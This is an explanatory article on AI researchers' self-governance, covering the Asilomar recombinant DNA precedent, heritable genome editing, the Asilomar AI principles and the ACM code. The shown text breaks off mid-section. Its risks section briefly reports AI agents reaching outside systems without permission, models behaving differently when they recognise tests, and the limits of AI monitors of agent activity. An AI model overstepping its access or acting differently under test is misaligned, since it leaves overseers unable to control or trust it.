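# Self-governance by AI researchers, and AI education, as responses to the risks of advanced AI

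## What self-governance by researchers means and which risks it addresses

Self-governance by AI researchers means that people who study and build artificial intelligence, or their institutions, set rules for their own work and follow them without being legally required to. These rules can cover what they study, what they publish, how they test a system before releasing it, and which jobs they take. Much of the concern centres on frontier developers, organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train some of the most capable AI models. Education matters because researchers who police their own work need to be able to recognise its dangers.

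In a recent example of self-governance, Anthropic set itself two rules that it is free to revoke. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

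A professional norm is a shared expectation about how members of a field should act. It is looser than a written rule, and colleagues uphold it with approval, blame or exclusion, whereas a legislature passes a statute and public authorities enforce it. The distinction is less clear in practice. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that companies, universities and other organisations often end up practising a kind of "private" regulation through guidelines, internal policies and technical standards. Statutes also apply to some researchers who may think they are exempt. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that publishing a model or system, which is ordinary academic practice, may void the research exemptions in the European Union's AI Act. Gasser and Schmitt (2019), in *The Role of Professional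 Norms in AI Governance*, see some promise in norms that develop from the bottom up, but think that norms can play only a limited part and are not enough alone.

### The tools, and who can withhold what

A research community has roughly seven tools for limiting its own work:

- Statements, in which researchers sign a public text about what should happen. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. A signature commits nobody to any particular conduct.
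- Codes of conduct, which put expectations in writing. A frontier developer's nearest equivalent is its company safety policy, a published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.
- Conditions on publication, as when a conference accepts a paper only if the authors discuss its possible harms.
- Conditions on funding, as when a grant depends on safeguards.
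- Withheld results, where authors keep back a model, a method or a crucial detail. A milder version is staged release: publishing in steps, or to selected users first, so that someone can watch for harm.
- Moratoria, which are agreed temporary halts to a kind of research. (Anthropic's six-week delay is not one, since no other company agreed to join it.)
- Refusal to work on a project, for an employer or with a given source of money.

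*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on giving institutions the power to veto research, notes that research communities' codes and ethics statements typically lack any means of enforcement. Its proposed remedies include binding codes that commit members to refusing military funding, and "sanctuary" provisions to protect researchers who refuse it.

Enforcement, where it exists, depends on someone being able to withhold something the rule-breaker wants. Individual researchers can decline to collaborate with a colleague, review that colleague's work or write a reference. A university controls posts, students, laboratories and ethics board approval. Conferences can reject a paper or refuse future submissions, which matters in a field where careers depend on conference papers. Professional societies can withhold membership, prizes and offices, and funders can withhold money. A frontier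 developer has more leverage over its own staff than any of these, because it controls their salaries, computing power, access to unreleased models and whether they can publish at all.

This hold is very uneven. A company researcher who publishes little and needs no grant has little to fear from a conference, a society or a funder. Outsiders may also not know what there is to object to. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so much research could become automated without anyone outside seeing it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The employer's power can also work against the norm. In an article on the ethics of AI development, Madai describes developers who think their own work is unethical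 and who ask at conferences whether they should risk their jobs by putting ethics first.

Companies face a similar problem with each other. All of them might gain from restraint, but each gains by pressing on while the others hold back, which is known as a collective-action problem. *Pacing the Frontier* gives this as a reason for turning to government, arguing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma and adds that any that slow down see their share prices fall. OpenAI did pause the training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month. According to Business Standard, the company later said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

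### Three risks

Misuse of published capabilities is the oldest of these worries and the closest to ordinary scientific work. Once a researcher publishes a method, some code or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), they cannot recall it, and someone else can use it to do harm. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that university researchers have already built a prototype of a self-spreading computer virus from open-weight models. Access through a company's own service can also be enough for misuse. Martin cites an Anthropic report on users who tried to get its model Claude to help with research that could aid the building of biological weapons. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, accept that wider access to capabilities can strengthen defences, spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating.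 They say they do not know whether attack or defence has the advantage across catastrophic risks, but they favour caution once models can quickly improve enough to cause extreme catastrophes.

Loss of control means that people no longer control an AI system and its effects, temporarily or permanently. It can happen without a malicious human. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three categories: deviations; "bounded" loss of control, which can do great damage but which people can still contain; and strict loss of control. It classifies as bounded several 2026 incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, reached outside systems without permission. The underlying problem is that no developer has a method for training a model to reliably pursue the goals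 the developer intends. A model that pursues other goals is called "misaligned". Testing is also becoming less informative, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Chan and colleagues describe the extreme outcome as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They consider this possibility serious enough to prepare for, but do not assign it a probability.

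Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems, could outrun the people meant to oversee it. Pistillo and colleagues collect figures from the companies, which each disclose them voluntarily and by their own metrics. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. This means people read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. That might be tolerable if the monitors were trustworthy, but they are AI systems too, and Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. Companies have handed over decisions least, and humans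 still set the broad direction of research and approve releases. But Anthropic also reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and companies in a race have an incentive to cut that time.

It is much less certain how fast this could happen. Chan and colleagues base their analysis on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, each improvement in software yields more and better artificial researchers, but further improvements also become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added research effort and progress slows; at exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace; above 1, it accelerates. Estimates from historical data on three subfields of AI put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and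 a half, and what now takes a year would take five weeks. But other constraints may well slow it. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and it is not known whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce this acceleration. Training runs that last three months or more would also slow progress.

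There is reason to worry about oversight even if the high estimates are wrong. Clymer and colleagues call it "adaptation lag" when safety measures and government fall behind capabilities, and in 2025 they thought this lag had arguably begun. Even a modest lag could do serious harm where the danger is physical. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and inject them one patient at a time.

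Publication rules and withholding results are suited to preventing misuse because they apply when work leaves the laboratory, but they do little about an agent already running inside the company that trained it. For loss of control and automated research, any help from self-governance has to come mostly from company safety policies, agreements between developers, or employees who are willing to object.

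### Outside pressure and inner motives

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, sorts these measures into extrinsic and intrinsic ones in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). Extrinsic measures put constraints or incentives on AI researchers so that they choose beneficial designs even when they do not want to. Intrinsic measures make them want to choose such designs. Statutes are extrinsic, but self-governance can be too, because most institutional policies are extrinsic. For example, a conference uses an extrinsic measure when it rejects papers without an ethics statement.

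Extrinsic measures are based on the assumption that people would otherwise do the wrong thing, so they generally need ways to detect and punish non-compliance. They also provoke reactions, which can be good or bad. Baum's example of a good reaction is the response to laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs, which mostly work although hardly anyone enforces them. His example of a bad one is the response to a ban on burning the American flag, which some people expect would lead to more flag burning in protest. A rule for AI researchers could provoke either kind of reaction, and Baum argues that the outcome will depend partly on what researchers already want.

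Intrinsic measures include cultivating social norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, presenting safe work as attractive and stigmatizing harmful work. Everitt, Lea and Hutter highlight Baum's more psychological suggestion of getting researchers to declare publicly that they care about safety, then reminding them when they fall short, so that discomfort at the inconsistency brings their wishes into line with what they said. In a later paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) argues that shifting many researchers together, by making concern for society normal in the field, will often be more effective than persuading them one at a time. Each researcher who is won over can contribute to beneficial work and is also no longer a likely opponent of it. Baum also expects such norms to last, as norms against slavery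 and racism have, so that a norm people form around today's AI would carry over to more powerful systems.

Education belongs with the intrinsic measures. A course cannot forbid anything. If it works, it works by changing what researchers notice, what they think they are responsible for and what they would be ashamed to do. (A compulsory course is an extrinsic measure in its form, but its content still has to do its work from the inside.)

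The claim that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones is a reasonable hypothesis more than a finding about AI laboratories, because Baum acknowledged in 2017 that there was little research on promoting beneficial AI and drew on fields such as environmental protection instead. Intrinsic measures also leave the collective-action problem unsolved, since a chief executive can sincerely want to slow down and still not do it for fear that a rival won't.

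### Four levels of adoption

A measure is easy to overrate when many people have endorsed it, so it helps to distinguish four levels. A measure is declared when people endorse it, which a list of signatures establishes. It is formal when an institution writes it into its rules, which the text of the rules establishes. It is practised when people follow it, which requires evidence of their behaviour. It is effective when evidence shows that it changes what they do. People may fully comply with a rule that has no effect because it asks only for what they were already doing, so showing an effect requires comparing their behaviour with what would have happened anyway. That comparison is hard, and few people attempt it.

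In scientific publishing, for example, every major publisher, including Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, has formally required authors to disclose their use of AI since 2023. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) finds that academic publishing had never adapted its rules so quickly, but that implementation has stalled and the quick response has not led to effective governance. It attributes this more to incentives than to bad character, because disclosure benefits everyone collectively but puts the individual author at a disadvantage. An author who admits to having used a chatbot may meet a more suspicious reviewer, while one who keeps quiet avoids that risk and still benefits from the same trustworthy literature.

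## Biologists' limits on their own research: recombinant DNA and genome editing

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up such a molecule can copy it every time it divides, which made the technique both useful and worrying. In 1974 the biologists developing it asked each other to stop some experiments. They met the next year to agree on safety rules, and most of the work then resumed under them. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, a history written with AI governance in mind, think the scientists' own restraint was only a small part of what happened, although they note that people still routinely hail the episode as the leading example of scientists governing risky research. Forty years later, biologists tried to hold back the editing of human embryos for reproduction, mainly by issuing statements, but one researcher went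 ahead anyway.

### A moratorium on two kinds of experiment

Concern over recombinant DNA began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. She told a summer course that she intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene could spread among people, and he urged Berg to stop the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg at first saw no real danger, while Mertz was already uneasy about genetic engineering and told him she would not go on. Berg later held off too, because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

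By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Biologists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, replied with an open letter in July 1974.

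In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories asked only that researchers think carefully before doing the same with ordinary animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that nobody had demonstrated the risk and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

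The physicist Leo Szilard had tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission, but Berg's group went further and asked colleagues not to do certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody had the job of checking, so the evidence for this is presumably that no breach came to light. The narrowness of the request and the wait of only seven months for the meeting must have helped.

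### Asilomar and the containment scale

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Other accounts give about 140, probably because they leave out the press. Working groups had drafted proposals beforehand. The organisers turned these into a provisional statement by the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants argued over it section by section and voted by show of hands. Almost all accepted that every experiment should have containment designed into it, and a large majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead on that condition.

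Containment could be physical or biological. Physical containment keeps the organism in the room. Biological containment means working with bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, and with carrier DNA that cannot pass into other hosts. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, laid down that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments roughly as follows:

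| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
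| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses; DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria with little ability to multiply elsewhere |
| High | Work that could produce severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from highly pathogenic organisms; toxin genes; cultures above 10 litres that could make harmful products | None adequate, so researchers should wait |

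The two kinds of containment could partly substitute for each other. Researchers who used a more thoroughly disabled bacterium could work in a less elaborate laboratory. The participants agreed to share such strains freely, which gave everyone a practical reason to welcome safer methods. They treated the scale as provisional because they knew they were guessing at many of the risks, and they expected to move experiments up or down as evidence came in.

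The participants did not decide who would monitor compliance. The organisers had drafted a section on this, but the participants never discussed it, and the organisers left it out of the published statement because it mostly concerned US institutions. Enforcement therefore fell to whoever turned the statement into rules.

### Rules attached to grant money

In the United States, NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (the airlocks and showers used for the most dangerous pathogens), and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3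 also required researchers to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

The NIH guidelines were conditions on funding and were not backed by statute. NIH (1976) applied them from the day of their release to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. A biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work, and NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who violated the guidelines. That was a serious threat, since NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA projects. A committee of federal agencies later agreed to require the same compliance from everyone the agencies funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). But a company spending its own money could lawfully ignore the guidelines. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to look for ways to extend them to all research. Congress considered bills to do so but passed none.

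Researchers sometimes broke the rules that applied to them. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF who was racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi thinks he did so by mistake, but his group learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the resulting bacteria before eventually destroying them. The breach came out only because rumours reached the university's administrators. An observer of Boyer's laboratory in this period reported that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

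Boyer found a legal way around the NIH guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene would have required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech, the company he had founded in April 1976, paid chemists to build an artificial gene. The guidelines did not cover this because they addressed the danger of unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA, which an artificial gene does not contain. This approach removed most of the hazard that worried NIH, which is roughly what a good safety rule should achieve, even though it looks like evasion.

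NIH had included a way to amend the guidelines, and it loosened them as the evidence improved. According to a report in the US *Federal Register* in March 1978, the danger to the general public was too low to matter in practice. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in January 1980.

The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with avoiding potential problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. It is easier to accept that they left researchers free than that they avoided problems. If the experiments were nearly harmless, there would have been few accidents even without guidelines, so the lack of accidents is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented any. There is better evidence that they changed behaviour. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists Boyer hired, later recalled that the controversy had made Genentech change its plan. On the four levels of adoption, the biologists'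 limits were declared, formal and mostly practised, and they had some effect on what people did, though it is unknown whether they averted any harm.

### The missing subjects and the missing public

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out discussion of two subjects: the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the new techniques in weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, but he proposed talking about eugenics and about who should control the direction of research, and they did not invite him. Signer belonged to a group that thought scientists alone should not decide who would benefit from genetic engineering and who would bear the risks. Nearly everyone at the conference worked in the life sciences, apart from some lawyers and the press. When NIH later held a hearing on its draft guidelines, Roy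 Curtiss, a prominent researcher, pointed out that people might suspect the scientists who helped write them of having a stake in the outcome.

Some did have a stake. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter calling for restraint, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg knew about the application and, according to a historian Yi cites, worried that publicity might derail the safety discussions. The application was not widely known among researchers in the field before or during the conference.

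The organisers had answers to much of this. Baltimore excluded weapons and human engineering because he thought questions of values and politics would obscure the technical discussion of biohazards, and the organisers said they limited attendance so that people could speak frankly about risk. Cohen said he would gain nothing personally from the patent. He also argued that Stanford could use it to promote safety by licensing it only to companies that followed the NIH guidelines, which would have extended the guidelines to private laboratories outside NIH's reach. Yi finds little evidence that this worked. Berg later said that the moratorium had slowed research only briefly and that a common set of rules had then helped it move forward safely. In 1995 he and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer said that the scientists' openness had helped spare them restrictive legislation.

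Baltimore was probably right that a wider agenda would have made agreement impossible in four days. But the conference left questions about weapons, profit and human engineering unresolved, and the people who cared about them had no reason to feel bound by its conclusions.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, the public got its say afterwards. On the evening of the day that NIH released its guidelines, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on whether the research should happen in the city at all. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The city then set up a review board to work out rules, with a complete ban threatened if it failed. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn of 1976, heard researchers explain their experiments to non-specialists and staged debates between rival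 safety protocols. It ended up asking for more than NIH did, including a permanent biohazards committee and regular inspections of laboratories. The city council adopted the resulting ordinance unanimously in February 1977. (The National Library of Medicine's history states that no local legal controls became law in the 1970s, which the Cambridge ordinance contradicts.)

The ordinance covered recombinant DNA research in Cambridge regardless of who funded it, which closed a gap in the federal guidelines within the city. It did not drive research away, and Cambridge became a centre of biotechnology nicknamed "Genetown". Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the public process with creating trust and clear rules that allowed companies to grow. That is plausible, though a city with Harvard and MIT in it might well have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. There is firmer evidence that non-specialists,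 given a few months and patient explanations, were able to write technical rules that researchers could work under.

### Heritable genome editing and He Jiankui

Genome editing changes an organism's DNA at a chosen point, and the tool CRISPR made it much easier. Edits to an adult's cells affect only that person, but edits to an embryo can pass to all later generations, so scientists call embryo editing heritable or germline editing.

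In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organising committee declared that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and society broadly agreed on the proposed use, and that even then it should happen only under regulatory oversight. According to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, the committee left regulation to each nation but urged the international community to establish norms. By 2018, more than 50 countries and organisations had produced at least 61 reports and statements on the ethics of germline editing.

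In late November 2018, as delegates arrived in Hong Kong for the second summit, they learned that one of the invited speakers, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls, born about a month earlier. The edits targeted CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. The organisers let him speak. The chairman, David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference 43 years before, told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge accept that the 2015 statement failed to stop He, though they found it useful as a standard to judge him by.

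In 1976, a biologist who ignored the NIH guidelines risked losing the grant that paid for the laboratory. The 2015 committee had nothing to withhold from someone in He Jiankui's position. Chinese investigators reported in January 2019 that He had raised his own money and forged an ethics approval, so he avoided oversight by both a funder and a local ethics committee.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan, and also convicted two of his collaborators. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because implanting edited embryos violated China's official guidelines but was not a specific crime. China made it one through a criminal law amendment that took effect in March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

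Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, writing after a third summit in 2023, knew of no further attempts at heritable editing, but they were reluctant to credit the summit statements. Fear of prison is an obvious alternative explanation, but He Jiankui's disgrace, existing bans in many countries and the immaturity of the technique could also explain it. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors. In 2019, some scientists and ethicists, including Eric Lander and Françoise Baylis, called for an explicit global moratorium with a means of enforcing it. They met strong resistance from researchers who did not want limits that the scientific community could not lift on its own.

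### Whether AI research meets the conditions of 1975

Organisers have since used the Asilomar setting for meetings on climate intervention in 2010 and AI principles in 2017. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports another in April 2026, on AI's effect on nuclear and biological weapons. The circumstances that helped the biologists in 1975 are harder to reproduce: there were few laboratories, one funder dominated, physical barriers could contain the hazard, and there was little commercial money in the field.

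Because there were few laboratories, most of the key researchers could meet in one room and would hear if a colleague ignored the limits. This is the condition that AI research comes closest to meeting. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so few parties would have to sign an agreement. But such an agreement would do much less about the misuse of open-weight models that are already public, and He Jiankui's case shows that one determined person can be enough to defeat a norm.

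No funder has the kind of power over frontier AI developers that NIH had over biologists, because the developers pay for their research with money from investors and customers. The closest equivalent is an employer's power over its own staff. But an AI company profits when its researchers move fast, so it has a conflict of interest in disciplining them for going too fast. NIH had no such conflict, since it was not itself racing to clone insulin.

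Containment is possible for AI in a weaker form. Developers can run a model in an isolated computing environment, much as biologists put bacteria behind an airlock, and can control who has access to it. However, the incidents of 2026 showed that agents can still reach outside systems. The gap is bigger for the biological containment in the 1976 scale. A biologist could work with a strain that would almost certainly die if it escaped, and could test whether it would. Nobody knows how to build a highly capable model that would be reliably harmless outside its enclosure, and such harmlessness would be hard to check because models can recognise tests. Laboratories also have no measure for AI as definite as one survivor in 100 million.

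Recombinant DNA research was free of commercial interests only briefly. Stanford filed its patent before the Asilomar conference met, and Genentech was founded two months before NIH issued its guidelines. Within a year of the guidelines, researchers racing to produce insulin were breaching them or finding ways around them. In AI, commercial investment came before the rules. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts the 1974 moratorium with the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, after which development appeared to speed up. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started an AI company. Herzog and colleagues observe that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often not restricted models that make them money.

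## Principles and codes of conduct for AI researchers

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of 25 researchers to consider where their work might lead. AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other questions, whether guidelines for research would be worth having. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which its chairs chose partly for its association with the biologists' meeting of 1975. The chairs thought the two situations were different, however. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explained that the biologists had faced a fast-moving technique with a moratorium already in place, while AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

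The panel's interim report contains no guidelines. The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on nearer-term problems such as privacy. But it wanted more research on how to verify the range of things a complex system might do. It also warned that malware might one day learn and reason about its victims, and this warning has held up better than the reassurance it suggested.

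In a later presentation, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings of 2009 had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. He reported that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Researchers are unlikely to write rules against a danger they do not believe in, and the panel gave its colleagues nothing to endorse, so it did not reach even the declared level of adoption. The panel did have a successor. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running assessment project of that name back to it.

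### The 23 Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought more than 100 people to Asilomar to find out whether AI researchers agreed on how the field should develop. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a list of principles by looking for overlap. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list. At the meeting, small groups added principles, improved others and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees which versions they supported. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the attendees.

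Such a high bar makes the result more credible, but it also favours ambiguous wording. The principle on race avoidance is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but it does not specify any standards or what a team should do if its rivals refuse to cooperate. The principle on recursive self-improvement requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The principle on shared benefit is that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. A related principle is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

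The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatories, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers. Among the signatories are Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Signing did not require much agreement about the risks. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed even though he was bothered by the principle that warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from problems such as job losses.

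The principles have had little visible effect on the race between companies. Nine years after the Asilomar meeting, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help with a problem that cooperation between teams was supposed to solve. It is harder to say whether companies have broken the principle on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to help develop new ones, and both could claim that their controls are strict, since nobody has defined "strict". The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) recites the principles, but a resolution of this kind creates no legal duties. The principles are widely declared, but the 2017 text does not make anyone responsible for checking whether signatories follow them.

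### The ACM code and its penalties

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest society for computing professionals, has had a code of ethics since 1972. The 2018 revision, the first in 26 years, kept the primary obligation to use one's skills to benefit society and the environment. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reports that companies and their staff should reduce the ill effects of their technologies and, where they cannot, refrain from marketing some products. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* adds that they should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems, and work only in areas where they are competent.

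ACM intends its code to guide everyone in computing, but it can discipline only people connected with ACM. Under the enforcement procedures in place in 2022, ACM normally had to receive a complaint within 180 days of the alleged violation, and the chair of its ethics committee decided whether to pursue it. Penalties included a letter of admonishment, temporary bans from conferences, a ban on publishing with ACM, suspension and expulsion. A member who disputed a penalty could have a hearing, ordinarily before ACM's governing council, where any penalty needed the votes of three-quarters of all council members. ACM could also decline a complaint if another organisation had a more substantial interest in the matter, as might well be the case in a dispute over what a company's engineers should build.

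ACM rarely has occasion to use these powers. According to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, it receives five to ten complaints a year under the code, of which two to five fall within the code's scope and include enough evidence to investigate. It receives about 100 a year under its publication rules. ACM estimates that it affects millions of computing scholars and professionals each year, so either they almost never violate the code or, as seems much more likely, almost nobody uses it to hold them to account. The code is formal, since ACM's rules include it and set penalties for violations, but the complaints are very weak evidence of whether people practise it.

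### Whether reading the code changes decisions

A code could still work without complaints if people took it seriously. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

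Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of dilemmas. The researchers based most of these on questions that developers had posted to an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data, honesty to customers and taking an employer's data home. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. For each vignette, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

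McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any vignette, among either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals given the code of ethics were willing to write the test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 without it. Excluding two students who had spent very little time on the background pages made no difference to the results.

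The null result could mean that the code has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of roughly 25 percentage points or more. In the vignette about user data, 28% of the students with the code picked the first option, compared with 44% of those without it, and even this gap was not statistically significant. A code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably have missed its effect.

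The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested what the ACM code adds to a general appeal to ethics. This is a harder test than comparing the code with nothing. Participants read the code once, for a hypothetical job, with no colleagues to object and no penalty for ignoring it. They reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do in a real job. The result is good evidence against expecting much from giving developers a code and telling them to follow it, but weak evidence about a code that an employer teaches and enforces.

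Research in other fields fits that reading. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. A 2010 meta-analysis of studies of unethical decisions at work, by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, helps explain the difference. It found that enforcing a code had a detectable effect, but merely having one did not.

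A secondary finding was more encouraging. None of the nineteen students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would write the software. The researchers suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than codes do, which would be useful to teachers. But they did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already be more conscientious.

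### What medicine has and AI lacks

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, offers an explanation of why principles might do so little. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviews found that these had converged on something close to the principles of medical ethics. He argues that principles work in medicine because of four supports that AI development does not have:

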